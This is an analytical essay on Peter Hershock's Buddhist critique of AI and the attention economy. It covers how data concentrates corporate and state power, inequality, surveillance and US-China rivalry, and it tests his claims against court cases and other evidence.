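# Peter D. Hershock on intelligent technology, inequality and the concentration of corporate and state power

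## Hershock's work and the ideas his analysis uses

Peter D. Hershock is a philosopher at the East-West Center in Honolulu who uses Buddhist ideas to analyse artificial intelligence, big data and the economy built around them. He argues that digital companies turn people's attention into data, and the data into wealth and power, and that governments permit this because they want the same data. He adds that in the process people lose some of their ability to decide what is worth wanting. His argument depends on a few distinctions, most of them from Buddhist thought and one from two political scientists.

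Hershock trained in Asian and comparative philosophy and directed the Center's Asian Studies Development Program. He is now an Adjunct Senior Fellow there, according to the biography accompanying his talk *Existential Risk or Evolutionary Opportunity?* He also helped launch the Center's Humane Artificial Intelligence initiative, a forum on what it would mean to align AI with human values when people understand that goal so differently.

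In AI & Faith's *Featured Interview with Peter Hershock*, Hershock says that two stays abroad led him to the subject. In Bali in the mid-1980s he met children who could discuss the American television series *MacGyver* but did not know the *Mahābhārata*, one of the great epics of their own Hindu tradition. He concluded that media had become a colonizing force that took over consciousness, as earlier empires had taken land and labour. The second stay was a fellowship at Peking University in 2017–18. The Berggruen Institute (2017), which funded it, announced his project as applying Buddhism to the study of AI. In China he watched smartphones and social media spread through daily life at a speed he had not seen before, and he came away convinced that the rest of the world was going the same way and ought to "put the brakes on". These impressions from his travels explain where his thesis came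 from but do little to support it.

Most of the relevant writing dates from 2020. Hershock gave a lecture at Harvard that February, *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Attention Economy*, and followed it with two working papers for the East-West Center, *Inequality, Social Cohesion and the Post-Pandemic Acceleration of Intelligent Technology* in May and *Ethics and the Risks of Intelligent Technology* in October. The journal article *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Great Game* is also from 2020. His book *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021), which he began during the fellowship, gives the fullest statement of his argument. A short essay from January 2025, *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, restates it for readers who worry about AI safety. Nearly all of this work predates ChatGPT. Hershock uses "intelligent technology" to mean big data, machine learning and AI together with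 the social practices around them, and he mostly has in mind systems that rank, recommend and predict.

### Tools and technologies

For Hershock, a tool is an object with a location and a function. People can judge it by how well it works, and they can decline to use it, an option he calls "exit rights". He describes a technology as a system of practices that has grown up around tools and has values built into it. People take part in a technology, much as they take part in the life of a city, and it changes how, whether and why they do things. They have no real exit from it. Someone who refuses to own a smartphone still lives among employers, banks and friends who expect one.

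Hershock defines technology so broadly that he counts even marriage and systems of investment and exchange as working technologically, because they too structure people's intentions and extend the reach of those intentions. This definition later lets him treat an advertising market and the software behind it as one system.

The line between tools and technologies is less clear than Hershock suggests. He classes electricity grids among the tools that people can always opt out of, but few households would agree that they can opt out of electricity. The Buddhism & AI Initiative's later essay *AI as Karmic Accelerator* draws on Hershock's scholarship, and he co-founded the Initiative, though the essay is not his alone. It accepts that a tool such as the smartphone can become practically impossible to refuse, and treats this as the start of a "new relational dynamic". If so, exit rights come in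 degrees, and the question for any system is how hard it is to leave.

Guns are Hershock's main example. American gun rights advocates hold that guns don't kill, people do. If the problem lies in the tool and its user, the remedy is a safer tool, such as a gun with a biometric lock that lets only the registered owner fire it. Such a lock would stop a child from firing a parent's pistol, but it would do nothing about weapons technology. By this Hershock means all the practices through which people have learned to inflict harm from as far away as possible and to see the advantage of doing so. Weapons technology changes what attack and defence mean, both in a home with a violent member and between states that fear each other's intentions, even when nobody fires a weapon. On this account, a mass shooting comes at the end of a long distortion of human relationships in which killing at a distance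 has come to seem a reasonable way out.

Hershock offers no evidence on how much of the violence the technology explains and how much the mere presence of the tool does. Countries that restrict guns would be an obvious place to look. But he needs the example only to show that a fix that works at the last moment before the harm doesn't change the conditions that led to it.

### Accident, misuse and structure

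Hershock also takes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) a division of risks based on the same idea about causes. They observed that most discussions of AI recognised two kinds of danger, accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, a person uses the system for a harmful purpose, such as forging a video. Both categories focus on "the last step in a causal chain". Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the conditions and incentives under which everyone acts.

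Their example is the First World War. On one prominent reading, European railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war even though the trains ran as intended. Historians still dispute this reading, but the example suggests a useful test: a risk is structural if one person behaving better would not have reduced it much.

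An apparent accident can also have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and a new chief executive was reportedly considering closing the unit.

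Hershock uses the division to classify inequality. If a lender's scoring algorithm is trained on skewed data, or uses a zip code as a stand-in for an applicant's repayment record, the fault is an accident of design and engineers can correct it. If a for-profit college uses prediction to find single mothers and recent veterans who are likely to accept a predatory loan, regulators can demand audits and punish it for misuse. But even if both repairs succeed, so that the scores are accurate and the people who use them are honest, schools, employers and lenders still rank everyone by predicted behaviour, and the predictions draw on each person's past and on the pasts of family and friends. A poor start then brings a low rank. Without any malfunction or misuse, that rank could lead to worse schooling and more expensive credit, which could in turn produce the record that justifies the next low rank.

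Hershock asks how the distribution of income, wealth and opportunity might change once behavioural prediction is everywhere, but he has not measured the answer. He complains that codes of AI ethics, with very few exceptions, omit this question. They call for systems that are safe, explainable, fair and protective of privacy, goals that engineers can define and test, and leave unemployment, social cohesion and entrenched inequality to politicians. A system that satisfies such a code gets a "green light" although nobody has considered whether it should exist.

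Hershock departs from his source, Zwetsloot and Dafoe, on privacy and on the remedy for structural risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list the erosion of privacy among structural harms, alongside monopoly and the displacement of labour. Hershock groups it with biased data, as a concern that lawyers and engineers can handle and that distracts from the structural ones. Their classification seems better, even by his own standards, since he later traces corporate power to the mass collection of personal data. To reduce structural risks, Zwetsloot and Dafoe want shared norms and institutions, and some way to punish rule-breakers, because no single actor can do so alone. Hershock thinks professional codes and international legal institutions may be enough for accidents and misuse. But he thinks structural risks call for long ethical deliberation across countries, cultures and generations, because he does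 not regard them as problems.

### Problems and predicaments

For Hershock, a problem arises when a means stops serving an end that people agree on, and they can say in advance what would count as a solution. A predicament arises when people become aware that their own values, aims and interests conflict. Better means cannot solve a predicament, because the ends themselves conflict. People have to resolve it by getting clear about the conflict and committing themselves to a different set of values.

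Climate change is Hershock's usual example, and the Buddhism & AI Initiative explains it. Cutting vehicles' carbon emissions is a problem, which hybrid and electric cars solve, but climate change as a whole is a predicament because slowing it means rearranging economic, political and cultural values that people hold alongside their wish for a stable climate. Hershock notes that scientists recognised towards the end of the nineteenth century that burning fossil fuels might alter the climate, and that hard evidence has accumulated for more than fifty years. A shortage of information therefore does not explain why humanity still cannot be certain of avoiding catastrophe.

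In the New Great Game article, Hershock also classes rising inequalities of wealth, income, risk and opportunity as a predicament. He does not work through this case in the same way, but the conflict would presumably be between wanting a fair society and wanting the choice and convenience that the largest platforms supply. An obvious objection is that a predicament is a conflict among *our own* values, while the people who gain from inequality are mostly not the people who lose by it. That looks like an ordinary conflict of interest, which a tax or a competition authority could reduce without changing anyone's values. To call inequality a predicament, Hershock has to show that winners and losers sustain a single system together, and he turns to Buddhism to do so.

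### Interdependence, karma and wanting

Hershock draws on the Buddhist premise that all things arise interdependently. In his strong reading, relations come first, and separate individuals are abstractions from them. He values the idea more as therapy than as theory. Someone who takes it seriously stops attributing trouble and suffering to chance or fate and starts to ask what patterns of conduct produced them.

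Hershock uses the word "karma" for how those patterns work. Lasting habits of valuing, intending and acting lead to outcomes and opportunities that match them. His argument does not depend on rebirth, a sense of the word that the Buddhism & AI Initiative explicitly sets aside. *Consciousness, Attention, and Intelligent Technology*, a June 2024 feature in Buddhistdoor Global, compares karma to roads, which are produced by how people travel and then shape how people travel. Hershock almost certainly wrote the feature, since it shares whole sentences with the essay he signed seven months later.

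Hershock therefore sees responsibility as shared. In the AI & Faith interview, he grants that companies and governments deserve much of the blame for misusing data, but adds that nothing can happen without people's willing engagement. This answer to the objection about winners and losers is only partly convincing, because if nobody has effective exit rights from a technology, the engagement of those who lose out can hardly be called willing.

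The karmic pattern most important to Hershock's argument is a spiral of wanting. He argues that we can become more skilled at satisfying our desires only by also becoming more skilled at having them, which requires a continual sense of lack. But if we continually feel a lack, we cannot finally want what we get, because then the wanting would stop. Always getting what we want therefore produces more want, and dissatisfaction grows along with success. Similarly, people who aim at ever greater control must keep seeing their circumstances as in need of it.

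The first step is doubtful as a claim about human beings in general, since a thirsty person can become very good at finding water without cultivating thirst. The claim fits a business much better, because a company that earns its revenue by satisfying desires needs a fresh supply of them. Hershock accordingly writes that digital platforms accelerate "desire turnover". He keeps the Buddhist distinction between *taṇhā*, the craving that compels a person, and *chanda*, the desire to act well that can become a root of wisdom, so he does not condemn desire as such.

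### The ethical singularity

Hershock calls ethics "the art of human course correction". People ordinarily use intelligence to find better ways to reach the aims they already have, and ethics begins when they use it to judge among those aims.

To correct course, people have to notice that their values conflict and attend to the conflict long enough to form a different intention. Hershock therefore holds that there is no freedom of intention without freedom of attention. He argues that intelligent technology puts pressure on this capacity in two ways. First, whereas earlier technologies passively transmitted human intentions, machine learning systems infer what people value from the data they leave behind and reinforce those values, including the conflicts among them, at a speed no deliberating body can match. Second, the attention economy, in which companies earn money by capturing attention,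 uses up the attention that deliberation needs. Learning algorithms also add no caution, because their only risk is being wrong, whereas living creatures evolved under the threat of death.

If the process goes far enough, it ends in what Hershock calls an ethical singularity. In the Harvard lecture he defined this as the point at which evaluating systems of values "acquires infinite value". The October working paper repeats that wording and adds that the room for further course correction collapses, so that people can no more escape their conflicting values than light can escape a black hole. The two descriptions fit together if each chance to change direction becomes more valuable as fewer remain. However, "infinite" is a metaphor, and Hershock proposes no way to tell how near the point is.

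He contrasts the idea with the better-known technological singularity, at which machines surpass human intelligence and pursue ends of their own. In 2020 he called artificial general intelligence "a long distant worry". That judgement now looks wrong, but his argument does not depend on it, because machines that do exactly what people ask would be enough to cause the problem he describes. Hershock also allows for a happier outcome, in which the faster scaling of conflicts makes people feel the need for ethical deliberation sooner and take it up more systematically. He admits that the technology has not yet captured anyone's attention completely, but he worries that it is heading that way, given the commercial and political motives of those who pay for it.

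By January 2025 Hershock was making this point in the language of AI safety. He accepts that engineers need to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems deliver what their designers and users want, but he says that solving it is not enough. An "alignment predicament" would remain, because people want conflicting things and AI systems will amplify those conflicts as they get better at predicting and shaping what people want. If two rivals each have a perfectly obedient system, their rivalry gets worse. He now expects such risks to become real within one or two decades.

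The Buddhism & AI Initiative extends this to AI agents, which can act for long stretches without human oversight. It argues that these systems will worsen existing predicaments unless people deliberately and successfully design them to help resolve conflicts of value. On this view, the outcome depends on who builds the systems and what they are paid to build. The Initiative also warns of a "karmic singularity", in which people hand over so much judgement to machines that they lose the freedom of attention and intention on which democratic deliberation depends.

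## How attention and data concentrate wealth and corporate power

Hershock draws on the economist Herbert Simon to explain who pays for these systems and who grows rich from them. In 1971 Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Reading, watching and listening take time, so producers must compete harder for an audience as the amount of information grows. Priests and kings used incense and regalia to attract attention long before anyone could sell it. Newspapers, and later radio and television, gathered enough attention to make it worth selling to advertisers.

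Hershock calls that business the Attention Economy 1.0. Advertisers showed everyone the same advertisements for the same mass-produced goods, and learned little about people beyond what they bought and at what price. In the Attention Economy 2.0, which arrived with the internet and the smartphone, a company records what each person looks at, searches for and buys, and uses that to choose what to show them next. Hershock thinks this version tends towards monopoly, partly because of how networks grow and partly because users supply the data.

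### Why large networks get larger

In the Harvard lecture, Hershock contrasts networks with hierarchies such as universities. There, people's importance depends on how close they are to the provost or the head of department, and a graduate student gains nothing when the university admits a thousand more. A network becomes more valuable to its members as more people join, which gives others another reason to join. Its value also depends on the quality of what members exchange and on how readily activity leads to more activity.

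A count of possible pairs illustrates this, though the calculation is not Hershock's. Among n members, n(n − 1)/2 pairs could contact each other, so 10 members form 45 pairs and 100 members form 4,950. If the 100 people split evenly between two rival networks, only 2,450 pairs remain. The count exaggerates the benefit of size, since most members of a large network don't want to contact most of the others. But a rival that starts with 10 members must still attract people who can already reach 100.

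*Valuing Intelligence*, an undated handout that shares long passages with Hershock's article and is evidently his, concludes that successful networks absorb their competitors or deprive them of members, and that people come to see membership as necessary. Hershock calls this "lock-in". Users can close their accounts at any time, but they leave their friends or customers behind.

Lock-in of this kind is weaker than it sounds, because people can belong to several networks at once. Hershock cites Facebook's $1 billion purchase of Instagram, a photo-sharing service with 13 employees, to show how a winner uses its income to buy out each newcomer. (The purchase was in 2012, not 2013 or 2014 as he recalls.) But Instagram had attracted enough users to be worth that much while Facebook was already dominant. Network effects hadn't kept the rival out, so Facebook had to buy it. Whether a company relies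 on purchases or network effects matters because a competition authority can block a purchase but can't stop people from wanting to be where their friends are.

### Users as customers and suppliers

Hershock says that users do "double duty" as customers, to whom companies address goods and services individually, and as producers of the data on which machine learning systems train. Every click helps a system predict more accurately what will hold that person's attention, and better predictions bring more clicks. This loop favours large companies even where users never interact with one another. For example, a search engine with more users can learn from more searches.

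In the lecture, Hershock illustrates the loop with a story about a friend who left her wedding ring in a hotel. She discussed the loss in a rental car, arranged to call the hotel, and at the next stop saw advertisements for wedding bands. Hershock concludes that something in the car had been listening. The story cannot support that conclusion, since a search or message about the ring could have triggered the advertisements, or they could have been a coincidence. *Valuing Intelligence* gives a more ordinary example, Netflix, whose recommendations reportedly earn it $1 billion a year by getting subscribers to pick a film within the 90 seconds they will spend looking before they try another service.

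However, more human data does not always produce a better program. According to the same handout, AlphaGo, which had reviewed millions of games of go, beat a human master and then lost 100 games to 0 to AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules. But go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a company trying to predict what a particular person will buy next week has no such rules to learn from, so records of past behaviour probably remain hard to replace for predicting desires.

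Some users have turned the idea of double duty into a legal claim. According to MediaPost's *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims* (2026), they allege that Facebook's monopoly let it obtain their personal data without paying them. On this theory, Facebook might have had to pay users for their data if it had faced real competition.

### The price of attention

On AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#7 Peter Hershock*, Hershock estimates the dollar value of what users give up. He says the average person spends six hours a day connected to digital media, and he values each hour at $5. Excluding the very old and the very young, he counts 6 billion people. At $30 each, they give up $180 billion a day, or about $66 trillion a year. The automatic transcript has him say "$40 trillion" a day, but that would require an hour to be worth about $1,100.

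Even the corrected figure of $66 trillion is more than half of what the world economy produces in a year, so it cannot measure what companies earn from attention. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) puts Google's annual advertising sales at nearly $400 billion, about 0.6 percent of that figure. Hershock estimates the value of the other things people might have done with their time. He also counts all six hours as lost, including those they would gladly have spent on a film or a call to a friend.

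He half concedes this when he supposes that the average might be two hours a day if the systems were worse at holding people's attention. Then only four hours a day count as captured, and the total falls to $120 billion a day, or about $44 trillion a year. Since both the $5 and the two hours are guesses, the calculation mainly shows that a small value per hour adds up to an enormous sum across billions of people.

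### A few winners

Hershock reports that Google and Facebook receive 83 percent of all new online advertising revenue in the world, and that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent receive another 15 percent. He cites an Axios article from June 2017. "New" presumably refers to growth in revenue, and a company can take most of one year's growth while holding a much smaller share of the market.

He also says the two American companies receive 73 percent of advertising revenue in the United States. *Valuing Intelligence* gives that figure for digital advertising, but in the lecture Hershock applies it to all advertising, including television and print, which must be a slip. These numbers are from the late 2010s, and he handles them loosely. Recent American court cases provide better evidence of whether the winners hold monopolies and how they got them.

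Google has lost two such cases. One judge ruled in 2024 that its search engine was an illegal monopoly, and in April 2025 another, Leonie Brinkema, ruled the same of its advertising technology, the software that auctions space on web pages to advertisers. Google owned both the server through which publishers offer their space and the exchange where the auction takes place. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) reports that the court found Google had tied the two together unlawfully, adopted dozens of policies that disadvantaged competitors and tilted auctions towards its own business, and overcharged publishers.

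Macpherson (2026) adds in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too* that Google had consolidated these layers of software partly through acquisitions. She directs policy at Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that wanted a tougher remedy, but her point fits Hershock's account of how winners deal with rivals.

The advertising case supports Hershock's conclusion better than his explanation. He holds that the structure of the digital economy favours monopoly, whereas the court found that Google had broken the law. Both may be true, since a company that has already grown large through network effects is well placed to tie its products together. Google overcharged publishers, which are themselves in the business of attracting attention. Hershock's account leaves out the possibility that a newspaper could hold its readers' attention and still lose much of the money to the company that runs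 the market where it sells that attention.

Neither judge broke up Google. In September 2025 the judge in the search case refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. A year later Brinkema let it keep its advertising exchange, concluding that divestiture was "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. ABC News reports that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 45 percent after the search decision, adding $1.3 trillion to shareholders' wealth, though enthusiasm about AI also helped. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides have appealed the search ruling and asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December.

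By contrast, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lost in the trial court when it accused Meta, Facebook's parent company, of monopolising "personal social networking services". According to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*, the suit was aimed at Meta's purchases of WhatsApp and Instagram, the kind of deal Hershock has in mind. The FTC has asked an appeals court to reinstate the case, as MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports.

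Meta's defence bears on Hershock's mechanism. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) quotes the company as saying that friends' posts make up less than 15 percent of what users see in Facebook's feed and 5 percent on Instagram. Meta has an interest in reporting low figures, and people may stay for the few posts from friends even when they scroll past many from strangers. But if the figures are roughly right, Meta relies less than it once did on networks of friends to keep its users, and more on prediction. A rival that predicts well could then win users without first persuading their friends to move.

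### From concentration to inequality

A dominant company that needs few employees makes a few people very rich. Facebook paid $1 billion for Instagram, which had 13 employees. That comes to about $77 million per employee, although owners and employees do not share such sums equally. Hershock says wealth has become so concentrated that the 80 richest people owned more than the poorest 3.5 billion in 2014, and the eight richest did by 2018.

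The figure of eight comes from the charity Oxfam, which published it in January 2017 and raised it to 61 a year later after getting better data on the poorest half. Most of the tenfold change Hershock describes therefore came from changes in the data. Either number would also include fortunes from property, inheritance, oil and retail. Hershock does not estimate how much the attention economy has contributed, so the comparison shows that inequality is extreme but not that platforms caused it.

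The claim that platforms widen inequality between countries is somewhat easier to support, at least for profits. All five of the advertising companies Hershock names are American or Chinese, so when they sell the attention of people in Peru or Nigeria, most of the profit presumably flows abroad. A comparison of company revenues would leave out two benefits, however. *Valuing Intelligence* suggests that smart health care could reach the half of humanity that lacks basic health services. Hershock also grants, on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, that social media keep Filipino families together when some members work overseas.

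Hershock's argument about income relies on a forecast about jobs. *Valuing Intelligence* cites a December 2016 US government report for the claim that 47 percent of core job tasks were "at risk" of automation within 20 years. In the lecture, this becomes a prediction that AI *will* carry out 47 percent of them by 2045. He includes white-collar workers such as doctors, lawyers and accountants as well as service workers. If software did take over their work, income would shift from these workers to the software's owners, but tasks at risk of automation may not end up being automated.

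Hershock's more original argument is that personal data lets companies fit their offers to the individual. In the working paper on inequality, he observes that firms have long profited by selling a range of products at different prices and levels of prestige. He calls the result of adding personal data "market differentiation and inequality production on data steroids". *Valuing Intelligence* mentions that companies already personalise prices as well as recommendations. A seller who can estimate what each customer would pay can charge the most to those with the fewest alternatives.

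Sellers could also use the same knowledge to offer poorer customers discounts that richer ones don't get. Whether they do this or overcharge depends a good deal on competition, since customers who can easily go elsewhere will leave a seller who charges too much. Personalised pricing is therefore most worrying in the markets that Hershock expects a few companies to dominate.

Prediction also distributes risk and opportunity, since rankings by schools, employers and lenders can hold people what Hershock calls "hostage" to their past. *Valuing Intelligence* adds bail, sentencing and parole, where someone can lose their freedom because of a bad prediction. Hershock makes the same argument about tastes, since a recommendation system that learns from what a person has liked will offer more of the same, and the person may never come across the alternatives. This is a much smaller harm than being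 refused a loan, but both depend on the same kind of record.

### Schooling as a market

Education is Hershock's fullest example of a public good that companies might absorb. When he wrote about it in May 2020, the pandemic had just moved almost every American student online. Four years earlier, only 6 percent of public school students had taken most of their courses online. Hershock saw an opportunity for companies that none of them could have created, and he expected it to last because falling tax revenues would leave governments looking for savings.

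He also thought the largest technology companies had little choice but to enter education. Their revenues were already so large that only a few sectors, defence among them, could give investors the growth they expected. American schools spent $696 billion a year, and higher education spent another $480 billion. Worldwide spending on educational technology was $157 billion in 2018, or 5 percent of all education spending, and a pre-pandemic market forecast put it at $420 billion by 2025.

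Education differs from other markets because governments pay for most of it and require children to attend, so suppliers gain public money and an audience that cannot opt out. Societies also try to pass on shared values through schools, and Hershock objects to letting firms whose first duty is to their shareholders shape that process. He does not spell out the effect on inequality, but it follows from his account of differentiation. If companies sell schooling in tiers, as they sell other services, some children will have small classes with a teacher while others will mostly have software.

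Hershock also worries that online learning produces a "social learning deficit" because digital contact fails to engage the brain systems people use to read one another's actions and feelings. In an experiment he describes on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, babies calmed down when their mothers talked to them over live video but soon cried when they saw a recording. This suggests that the problem is the lack of a response rather than digital contact in general, and a teacher can still respond to students in a live online class, though not in a recorded lecture. Most children have also gone back to classrooms, so the wholesale move online that he feared did not last. But companies can still sell software to in-person schools, and his point about who sets the aims of education applies there too.

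### Revenue that does not depend on attention

Much of the money in AI now comes from selling chips, renting out computing power and charging subscriptions. A company that sells chips to a data centre doesn't need to hold anyone's attention, so the attention economy explains less of the concentration than it seemed to in 2020. The evidence was mixed even then. Hershock concluded that the capture of attention drove the global economy from the fact that the seven largest companies by market value in 2019 were Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Facebook, Tencent and Alibaba. But only Alphabet and Facebook earned most of their revenue from advertising. Apple mainly sold phones, and Microsoft sold software and cloud services.

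Hershock could reply that attention matters to these businesses indirectly. Netflix charges a subscription but still works hard to keep people watching, because bored subscribers cancel. Alphabet and Meta pay for chips and data centres partly with advertising revenue, so some of the chipmakers' revenue comes indirectly from people's attention.

These replies do not address the cost of hardware. Building a leading AI model requires vast spending on hardware before the model has any users, which would favour a few rich companies even without advertising. Hershock's January 2025 essay still places the attention economy at the "commercial heart" of the revolution. His idea of double duty has held up better because it does not depend on advertising. A customer who pays for a chatbot may still provide data in every conversation, which the company can use to train its next chatbot.

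## How states use company data, and what the major powers compete for

Governments could stop companies from gathering much of this data by passing privacy laws and enforcing them. Hershock thinks they hold back because they want the data too. He argues that the commercial power of big data ultimately depends on states approving the erosion of privacy or keeping quiet about it. In return, governments gain ways to watch people and sway their opinions that they could hardly have built alone. He calls these deals "arranged marriages" between the attention economy and the surveillance state, and notes that they became established with very little public debate.

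In the Harvard lecture, Hershock remarks that people would once have called such an arrangement between business and government fascist. In the October working paper, he writes that "small numbers of global elites" broker these arrangements, but he does not say who they are or how they bargain. The exchange doesn't require a secret agreement, because a legislature can do its part by not passing a privacy law. On this reading, Hershock's claim is that corporate and state interests happen to coincide, and the extent to which they do varies considerably among his examples.

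### The examples and the evidence

Hershock says in the lecture that the US government can obtain all the data gathered on Americans whenever it wants, through "fusion centers" where corporations store it. He overstates the government's access and misdescribes the centers, which state and local authorities run to share information about threats with federal agencies, not to store corporate data. A US Senate subcommittee that examined the centers in 2012 found that much of their intelligence was poor or late. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police have generally needed a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company.

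But the loophole he has in mind does exist, because agencies can buy from data brokers some of the data they would otherwise need a warrant to demand. These purchases are a better example of the exchange he describes than fusion centers are. A report to the Director of National Intelligence, declassified in June 2023, confirmed that American intelligence agencies buy such data and warned that it can expose intimate details of people's lives.

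Hershock writes that the Chinese government has a legal right to all data produced in the country, and in the lecture he says that it regards all information as state property. Chinese laws on cybersecurity and national intelligence do oblige companies to help the police and the intelligence services, and individuals have little protection against either. But the power to demand data doesn't make the state its owner. A 2021 law gives people rights over the personal information that companies hold, and companies have sometimes resisted the state. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give their customers' loan data to a credit agency backed by the central bank.

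Hershock also describes China's social credit system as "commercially-designed", which conflates a company's score with a government system. Ant Financial, an affiliate of Alibaba, offered a voluntary score that earned customers perks such as waived deposits. The central bank considered licensing Ant and seven other companies as credit agencies but decided against it in 2017. The government's own system consists largely of regulatory records on businesses and blacklists of people who ignore court judgments. Some towns gave residents points, but this did not lead to a single national score for citizens. Genia Kostka, a political scientist, found in a survey published in 2019 that about 80 percent of Chinese internet users approved of social credit systems. If respondents felt free to answer honestly, that would support Hershock's view that people accept such arrangements willingly.

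The pandemic gave states a strong reason to ask companies for data. In May 2020 Hershock worried that emergency measures such as tracing infections by smartphone might outlast the emergency. Apple and Google, which controlled the phones in much of the West, designed a system that kept the record of a person's contacts on the phone and refused to support apps that collected those records centrally. Britain abandoned its centralised app in June 2020, partly because it worked badly on iPhones.

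His worry proved better founded in Asia. Singapore's government admitted in January 2021 that the police could use contact-tracing data in criminal investigations, although it had earlier said the data were only for tracing. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned the health codes of bank customers red to stop them from protesting about their frozen savings.

Hershock's last two examples are the 2016 Brexit referendum and American presidential election. He writes that people used social media to influence the first and "hack" the second, and he presents both as hints of what corporate and state power could do to public opinion. After a long investigation, the UK Information Commissioner concluded in October 2020 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had not taken part in the referendum campaign beyond some early inquiries. It is less clear whether Russia interfered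 in the referendum, because the British government never properly investigated, as a parliamentary committee complained that year.

In the American case the interference is well established. Robert Mueller, the special counsel, reported in 2019 that Russian operatives had run fake social media accounts and stolen Democratic emails. Eady and colleagues (2023), in *Nature Communications*, found no meaningful relationship between American Twitter users' exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in their attitudes or voting. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure. The study covered only one platform and did not examine the stolen emails. Even so, "hack" suggests a success that nobody has demonstrated. The Russian operation also did not require a marriage between the state and the companies, because the operatives used platforms that were open to everyone and deceived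 the companies that ran them.

### The New Great Game

Historians use "the Great Game" for the nineteenth-century rivalry between the British and Russian empires in Central Asia. Hershock extends the name to the whole imperial competition for land and labour. In the New Great Game, states and companies compete to exploit attention and colonize consciousness. Hershock uses "the colonization of consciousness" to mean that they shape what people notice and desire for their own commercial and political purposes.

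Hershock says each partnership between companies and a state creates its own national or regional form of "smart capitalism", which produces desirable citizens as well as desirable consumers. In a later article, *Beyond Digital Competition*, he describes the American approach to governing data as a "market" approach, in which the state claims to be neutral about what makes a good life and competition between views settles the rules. He calls China's approach "managerial". There, the state helps decide what the best life is and how to secure it for everyone.

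Hershock says much less about the European model, which is the hardest to fit into his account. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned social scoring and AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people's decisions. A legislature that fully supported the attention economy would be unlikely to pass such bans. But the Act exempts national security, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed making it easier for companies to train AI on personal data.

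Hershock thinks the same systems give individuals everywhere privileges to choose and, in exchange, give companies and states rights to control. He therefore rejects the way politicians and companies often present the contest, as a decision between a West that values choice and an East that values control. Shoppers on both Amazon and Alibaba get a vast range of options and hand over data that others can use to predict and steer them.

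He adds that the framing is convenient for those who promote it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives an example. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* the day after he attended Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." The investor Marc Andreessen had used the same threat to argue against safety regulation. Their interest in the framing does not make it false. Hershock's symmetry also has a limit, because someone who can sue a platform or vote out a government has ways of resisting control that a Chinese dissident lacks. He partly accepts this, saying on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast that nobody wants to live under a totalitarian regime and that freedom of choice is better than none.

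*Beyond Digital Competition* explains why both governments nevertheless believe that only one can win. They see data as a new factor of production, and digital infrastructure as the basis of a new kind of power. China has advantages in generating and controlling data. Since networks favour whoever is already ahead, a country with a large enough lead might lock the others out for good. Hershock dates China's "Sputnik moment" to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world champion.

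He thinks this reasoning misidentifies what the major powers are competing for. Empires competed for space, but today's rivals compete over time, and in particular over how finely they can follow people's attention and how quickly they can respond. He therefore considers faster downloads a less important benefit of 5G and 6G networks than the ability they give whoever runs the system to map how attention and influence spread in much greater detail. For example, a government that could watch a rumour spread minute by minute could answer or suppress it before most people had formed an opinion.

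Hershock expects neither likely result to be good. In "checkmate", one side sets the rules for the whole world. An American victory would probably spread populism, militarism and quarrels over basic facts, while a Chinese one would bring engineered harmony and hierarchy. He blames the contest rather than any essential flaw in either country, because each side has to exaggerate its differences from the other to win. In "stalemate", the world splits into separate digital blocs. Each bloc's systems then reinforce the values its government built into them, and everyone loses the benefits of shared data, such as earlier warning of a new disease.

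### Whether the rivals can separate

On the podcast, Hershock calls it an "illusion" that the Chinese and American economies could decouple. He holds that relations are more basic than the things they connect, so in his view the two countries' interdependence makes each of them what it is. Most people instead treat the countries as separate things that happen to trade.

This is too strong as a forecast about trade, because governments can reduce their trade ties if they will bear the cost. He and Heeks, writing in *St. Antony's International Review*, judge that the second Trump administration seems to be continuing a strategy of decoupling by reviving the trade war. European leaders prefer the milder term "de-risking", and Phenomenal World (2025) notes that the Draghi report on European competitiveness treated dependence on foreign supply chains as a central weakness.

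The philosophical claim still holds, but only because it predicts less. The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little, yet each built its army, its space programme and much of its politics around the other. In that sense, two countries could stop trading altogether and still shape each other. But Hershock underrates how states use economic dependence as a weapon. Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In 2025 Beijing tightened its controls on rare earths, which Western manufacturers need, and the two sides then agreed to a truce. Neither could have hurt the other this way if they had already decoupled, so the threats also gave both a reason to try to decouple.

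### Craving and coercion

Hershock believes that the new powers, unlike the old empires, have no need to take territory by force, because their systems dominate people by giving them what they want. In the interview *On The Ethical Challenge of the Predicament of AI* (Richard and Hershock, 2022), he describes systems that detect people's likes, fears and hopes, and then recommend ways of acting on them that profit whoever deployed the systems. He says the boundary between choice and compulsion has become practically insignificant.

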